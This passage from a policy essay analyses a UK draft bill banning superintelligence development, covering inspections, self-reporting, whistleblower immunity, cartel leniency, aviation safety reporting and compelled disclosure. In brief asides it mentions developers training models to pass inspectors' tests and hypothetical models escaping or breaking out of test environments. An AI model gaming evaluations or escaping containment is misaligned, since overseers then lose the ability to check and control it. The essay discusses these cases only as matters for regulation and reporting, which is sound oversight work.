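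Clause 25 also lets inspectors test a model without the developer watching and bar the developer from keeping the detailed results. This makes it harder to train a model to pass the test. But the developer may not learn exactly what the inspectors found, and the Home Secretary may release only general conclusions, so the public would learn little.

Clause 13 creates a separate offense that depends less on what developers say than the rest of the draft does. The government must prescribe precautions, such as filtering out training data that could improve a model's hacking, and a developer that fails to take them without a reasonable excuse commits an offense. The prosecutor doesn't have to prove that the developer had any particular aim. The penalty is a fine, at a level ministers would set later.

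Preservation notices under clause 27 would help with records that companies might otherwise delete. The Home Secretary could order a developer to keep information if she reasonably considered that it might be relevant to her functions under the law, even if she didn't suspect an offense. She could send a notice to every large developer on the day the law took effect, which would prevent a repeat of Google's deleted chats, at least for messages that already existed. A notice might not cover messages written later, because the clause refers to information "held by" the company. It also could not preserve spoken conversations that nobody recorded.

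Clause 19 makes it an offense to conceal information, but only information that clauses 12 and 13 require people to provide or keep. A developer could delete its mission statement and tell a newspaper that it only makes office software without committing this offense. Concealment also carries a sentence of only up to two years, while the concealed evidence could lead to a sentence of up to life, so an executive with an incriminating memo has a strong reason to destroy it.

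### Protection for people who report

Clause 23 requires the Home Secretary to create a self-reporting scheme, so that fear of prosecution doesn't deter people from reporting "accidental or unintended occurrences, results, or activities". A developer whose model unexpectedly learned to hack might qualify for the scheme if the developer had taken the prescribed measures to avoid an offense. A developer that reported its plan to build superintelligence probably wouldn't, because a plan is neither accidental nor unintended.

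Even a developer that qualified might hesitate to report because of clause 37. The clause would let the government use what it learned through the scheme only to carry out its functions under the law or to investigate and prosecute offenses under that law. This would keep a developer's secrets out of unrelated cases but let prosecutors use its report against it. The regulations could add stronger protection, but the draft doesn't require them to.

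A developer could also commit an offense before there is a scheme for reporting it. The offenses would take effect three months after the bill became law, but ministers would have six months to write the self-reporting rules, which could leave a gap of up to three months.

Clause 24 includes protections for whistleblowers, including anonymous channels and criminal penalties for employers who retaliate. They would also get immunity from prosecution if they acted in good faith and took reasonable steps to prevent the breach. But the immunity covers prosecution "under this Part", meaning Part 4 of the draft, while the offense of developing ASI is in Part 2. ControlAI presumably meant to protect an engineer who had worked on an illegal project and reported it, but she couldn't be sure of immunity unless the wording were fixed.

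### How a smaller, certain penalty can encourage confessions

The economic argument for rewarding self-reports comes from Kaplow and Shavell's *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994). In their model, the government inspects some people at random and fines those who have caused harm. Anyone who confesses pays a smaller but certain fine.

Suppose a company that breaks the law has a 20% chance of paying a £2 billion fine, so its expected fine is £400 million. It will confess if the fine for confessing is £400 million or slightly less. Breaking the law still costs it about as much on average, so the lower fine doesn't make the offense more attractive. The government also saves money. Inspecting 20% of 50 laboratories at £10 million each costs £100 million. If ten laboratories confess, inspecting 20% of the other 40 costs £80 million.

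In the 1991 working-paper version, Kaplow and Shavell also show that self-reporting makes at least some inspections worthwhile, even when they are so expensive that a government without it would do none. Self-reporting also reduces the law's need to rely on prison.

The model assumes that an inspection always reveals whether someone committed the harmful act. That assumption fits an AI developer's aim badly, because an inspector can see what Southern trained more easily than what it hoped to achieve. A developer that confessed to an unfinished project would also have to abandon it, which might cost more than the fine.

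The discount can't make up for weak detection either. If silence reduced Southern's chance of conviction from 20% to 5%, it would confess only if the reduced fine were £100 million or less. A fine that small would do much less to discourage the work. Self-reporting can therefore make a good inspection system cheaper, but it can't replace one.

### Leniency for the first to confess

Antitrust authorities reduce penalties more, but for fewer people. In the United States, the first company or individual to report a cartel may avoid criminal conviction and penalties altogether, according to *Criminal Cartel Enforcement* (2011), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO. Each member therefore has to worry that another will confess first.

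Nobody can count hidden cartels, so it is hard to tell whether leniency works. In *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, Miller (2009) modeled how the number of discovered cartels should change after the American government strengthened its leniency policy in 1993. Discoveries should rise at once if leniency improved detection, and later fall below their old level if it also discouraged companies from forming cartels. The government's criminal cases over 20 years were consistent with both effects.

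The timing of confessions is less encouraging. Zhou (2016), in *The Dynamics of Leniency Application and the Knock-on Effect of Cartel Enforcement*, counted 338 leniency applications in European Commission cartel decisions between 1996 and 2014. Companies made 184 of them (54%) after the Commission had opened an investigation. Zhou cites an estimate of 80–90% for the United States. Within a European cartel, an average of about 32 weeks passed between one application and the next, which is slow if leniency is supposed to make companies race to confess.

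A reform in February 2002 seems to have brought in more early confessions by guaranteeing full immunity from fines to the first company to give the Commission evidence before an investigation began. Before the reform, the Commission had received an early report in 24% of the cartels it detected, and afterwards the rate nearly tripled. These figures exclude undetected cartels. Zhou notes that an earlier study found no significant effect from the European program, although Zhou's own previous work found one.

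The UK draft makes this offer more vaguely. Under clause 23(4), the self-reporting scheme must reduce the liability of someone who helps the authorities investigate another person's offense, if they come forward before they are under investigation themselves. The clause doesn't specify the size of the reduction or favor whoever reports first. The European reform suggests that guaranteeing full immunity would attract more early reports.

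Unlike a cartel's secret, a laboratory's secret isn't shared with competitors, so the likely informers are the laboratory's own executives and engineers, who could report the company. They would face prison if they stayed quiet, and Werden, Hammond and Barnett (2012), in *Deterrence and Detection of Cartels*, call the threat of prison the greatest incentive for individuals to seek leniency. All three worked for the American agency that runs the leniency program, so they were not neutral. But their reasoning is plausible, since a company can find a way to repay an employee's fine but can't serve her prison sentence.

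Leniency for insiders who report would make silence riskier for the company. Suppose each person who knows the real aim has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. If ten executives know, there is about a 10% chance that at least one will report it. If 300 engineers know too, the chance is about 95%. The company could lower that risk by telling fewer people, but secrecy has its own drawbacks.

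Zhou also found that when the Commission raided companies in one cartel, applications for leniency rose in other cartels with some of the same members. AI researchers often move between laboratories, so an investigation of one might similarly persuade some of them to report what they had seen at another.

Leniency and whistleblower protection don't make it safer for a chief executive to give a speech, but they help indirectly because a speech adds less risk when an insider could provide the same proof.

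### What aviation does with mistakes

American aviation offers a better model for reporting dangerous test results. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can fine pilots and suspend their licenses, set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System with NASA in 1976. The FAA's *Aviation Voluntary Reporting Programs* describes it as confidential and non-punitive. A pilot who flies at the wrong altitude by mistake can report it to NASA, which has no power to punish him. According to NASA, the analysts who read the reports can't also work for the FAA or an airline, to avoid conflicts of interest.

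The pilot gets two kinds of protection. First, the FAA can't use his report as a basis for any penalty, except in cases involving accidents or crimes (Flying magazine). Second, he can avoid a penalty even if the FAA learns of the mistake from radar. To qualify, he must have reported within ten days of the violation, or of when he should have known about it, and have no other violation in the previous five years (NASA 2021). The FAA may still record that he broke a rule, but it won't fine him or suspend his license.

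The waiver doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents or a pilot's lack of competence. NASA passes reports of crimes to the authorities with the sender's name attached.

These exclusions make the system a poor guide to handling developers' stated aims, since a developer that intends to build superintelligence is deliberately committing a crime. But the system would suit many of the disclosures that the reckless offense now discourages. A laboratory whose model escaped from a test has usually made a mistake, and other laboratories need to hear about it quickly. The UK could change clause 37 to stop prosecutors from using such a laboratory's report against it. The reports could go to the AI Security Institute, which tests models for the government, instead of directly to the Home Office.

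Copying the aviation deadline would also reward laboratories for looking for problems. Suppose Northern discovers that its new model can break out of a test environment, reports this within ten days and stops the training run. Under clause 8 as drafted, its prompt response would count in its favor, but the report could still help prove that the risk was substantial. With an aviation-style rule, Northern would know before testing that reporting the result wouldn't make its position worse. If it continued training, the prosecutor could still use the training records.

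### What use immunity would cover

Use immunity would extend the first of the pilot's protections to statements of aim. If a developer told the regulator that it was trying to build superintelligence, prosecutors could not quote that statement in court, but they could still charge the developer based on other evidence. Full immunity would go further and let a developer escape prosecution by confessing.

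The hardest question is whether the rule should also cover evidence that investigators find because of the statement. If it covers only the statement, investigators can read the developer's report, visit the laboratory it mentions and use the training records they find there. A developer may see little difference between making such a report and confessing. If the rule also covers evidence found through the statement, the developer is much safer, but prosecutors may have to prove that they would have found every document without the statement.

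Oliver North's case shows how hard that can be. Congress gave the former White House aide immunity for his televised testimony about secret arms sales to Iran. An appeals court set aside his convictions in 1990 because the testimony might have influenced witnesses at his trial, and prosecutors dropped the case. A regulator could reduce this danger by keeping reports away from prosecutors, as NASA does with pilots' names.

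A prohibition also limits the protection that immunity can offer. Even if nobody went to prison, the Home Secretary could read a developer's report and suspend its work, so a developer determined to continue would have a reason to lie. The developers most likely to be honest are those unsure whether the law prohibits their work, such as a company that wants to automate AI research.

Immunity for confidential reports could also make developers less open with the public. If Northern can safely tell the regulator its aim but risks prosecution for repeating it in an interview, it will probably decline the interview.

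### A duty on every developer to report its goals

If disclosure is voluntary, Southern can gain an advantage over Northern by staying quiet. A law could remove this advantage by requiring every large developer to report its research goals once a year. Existing AI disclosure laws in California, New York and the EU don't require companies to state their long-term aims, so this would be a new duty.

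The duty would address one obstacle to unraveling, which is that outsiders can't tell whether a silent company has anything to disclose. Every developer would have to answer the same questions, so nobody could treat a missing answer as a sign of innocence. The law could base the threshold on computing power, so that a company couldn't avoid the duty by renaming its project.

The form should ask about more than superintelligence, because a company could answer "no" to "Are you trying to build superintelligence?" and argue about the definition later. Specific questions would be harder to evade. For example, the form could ask which research tasks the company plans to automate by 2028, what it rewards its largest models for, and how much computing power each project uses. Inspectors could compare the answers with training records and budgets.

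Some developers would still lie. *Penalizing Lies and Optimal Monitoring* (2019) argues that reports can improve enforcement even when a scheme can't make everyone truthful, because the government can punish the lies it detects. It is also easier to prove that a report was false than that a developer secretly intended to build superintelligence. If Southern reported that it wasn't automating AI research, and inspectors found a team doing it, the prosecutor could compare the report with what the inspectors found.

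Under the UK draft, ministers could probably use clause 13 to require some of these records, and clause 19 would then punish a developer that deliberately falsified them. A duty to report every long-term goal would probably need a new clause, because clause 13 concerns precautions.

### Limits on compelled statements

Under an intent-based ban, requiring developers to report their goals can force them to confess. The privilege against self-incrimination generally protects people from having to give evidence of their own guilt, but it works differently in the two countries.

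In the 1980s, British government inspectors required Ernest Saunders, the former chief executive of Guinness, to answer questions about a takeover, and prosecutors later used his answers at his trial. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 1996 that using them had made the trial unfair, and Parliament then restricted the use of compelled answers under many existing laws. A court might well refuse to admit explanations that inspectors demanded under clause 25 of the UK draft, even though clause 37 would let prosecutors use them. British prosecutors would therefore lose less from adding use immunity than it seems, because they might be unable to use this evidence anyway.

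The privilege offers less protection for documents that already exist. The European court distinguished Saunders' answers from material that authorities can obtain whether or not the suspect cooperates, such as documents seized under a warrant. Training records and old emails would usually be safer evidence than an explanation an executive was compelled to give.

American companies have no privilege against self-incrimination, so Congress could require them to file reports. Their executives do have that privilege, and an executive might refuse to answer questions if the answers could incriminate her personally. To make her answer, the government would have to give her immunity covering both her answers and any evidence derived from them.

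Who has to report also matters. In *Marchetti v. United States* (1968), the Supreme Court ruled that the government couldn't punish a gambler for failing to register, because gambling was illegal almost everywhere and registering would have exposed him to prosecution. Three years later, in *California v. Byers*, the court upheld a law that required drivers to stop and identify themselves after an accident. The main opinion stressed that the law applied to all drivers rather than to a group suspected of crime. A reporting duty on every developer above a computing threshold would look more like the law for drivers, while a duty only on developers pursuing superintelligence would look like the gambling register.

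Companies could also challenge the duty as compelled speech. American courts generally accept rules that require businesses to disclose plain facts about their products, but are more skeptical of rules that require a business to give its view on a disputed subject. In 2024, a federal appeals court ruled that California had probably violated the First Amendment by requiring social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. A question about computing power would be easier to defend than one about whether a company's work could lead to superintelligence. Keeping the answers confidential might help, but then the public would not see them.

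### One laboratory under three sets of rules

Suppose Northern expects to gain £200 million by stating its aim publicly, and a conviction would cost it £2 billion. By the earlier formula, B > Δp × L, it will speak only if this raises its chance of conviction by less than 10 percentage points. Suppose also that with a public statement as evidence, the prosecutor would win half the cases they would otherwise lose.

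Under a ban based on intent alone, the prosecutor has a 20% chance of convicting Northern without the statement. With it, the prosecutor would also win half of the 80% of cases that would otherwise be lost, raising the chance to 60%.

If the law adds a recklessness offense, prosecutors can also use Northern's test results. Suppose their chance of conviction is then 80% with the statement and 60% without it.

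Suppose instead that the law keeps the intentional offense and adds mandatory reporting, with use immunity that covers only the report. Northern reports its aim truthfully, and the report helps inspectors find other evidence that raises the chance of conviction from 20% to 40%. A public statement would raise it to 70%.

| Rules | Chance of conviction if Northern says nothing publicly | Chance if it states its aim publicly | Increase in expected fine from speaking |
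|---|---|---|---|
| Intent alone | 20% | 60% | £800 million |
| Intent plus recklessness | 60% | 80% | £400 million |
| Intent plus mandatory reporting with use immunity | 40% | 70% | £600 million |

Northern keeps quiet in public under all three sets of rules. The reckless offense halves the added cost of speaking, but Northern would speak only if prosecutors had a better than 80% chance of convicting it without the statement. The reckless offense does more to discourage the work itself, because it raises a silent Northern's expected fine from £400 million to £1.2 billion.

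Under mandatory reporting, the regulator learns what Northern wants to build if Northern tells the truth. Telling the truth adds £400 million to Northern's expected fine. If inspectors have a 50% chance of catching a lie, the penalty for lying must exceed £800 million to make honesty worthwhile. It would have to be higher if an honest report could also lead to a suspension. Clause 19 sets no maximum fine, so a court could in principle impose one that large.

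Legislators could restore some public openness by extending the immunity to a published copy of the report, much as the 1995 safe harbor protected companies' forecasts. Northern could then gain £200 million by publishing its aim, without adding to its risk. Prosecutors would lose little, because without the immunity Northern would have said nothing they could quote. They would still have a 40% chance of conviction from the other evidence, compared with 20% under a rule based on intent alone.

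Immunity for the published report would weaken enforcement more when a founder would have announced the aim whatever the law said. The chance of convicting that founder's company would fall from 70% to 40%. Legislators could limit this drop by protecting only the answers on the official form, so that speeches, investor presentations and anything the company said before the ban could still be used as evidence.
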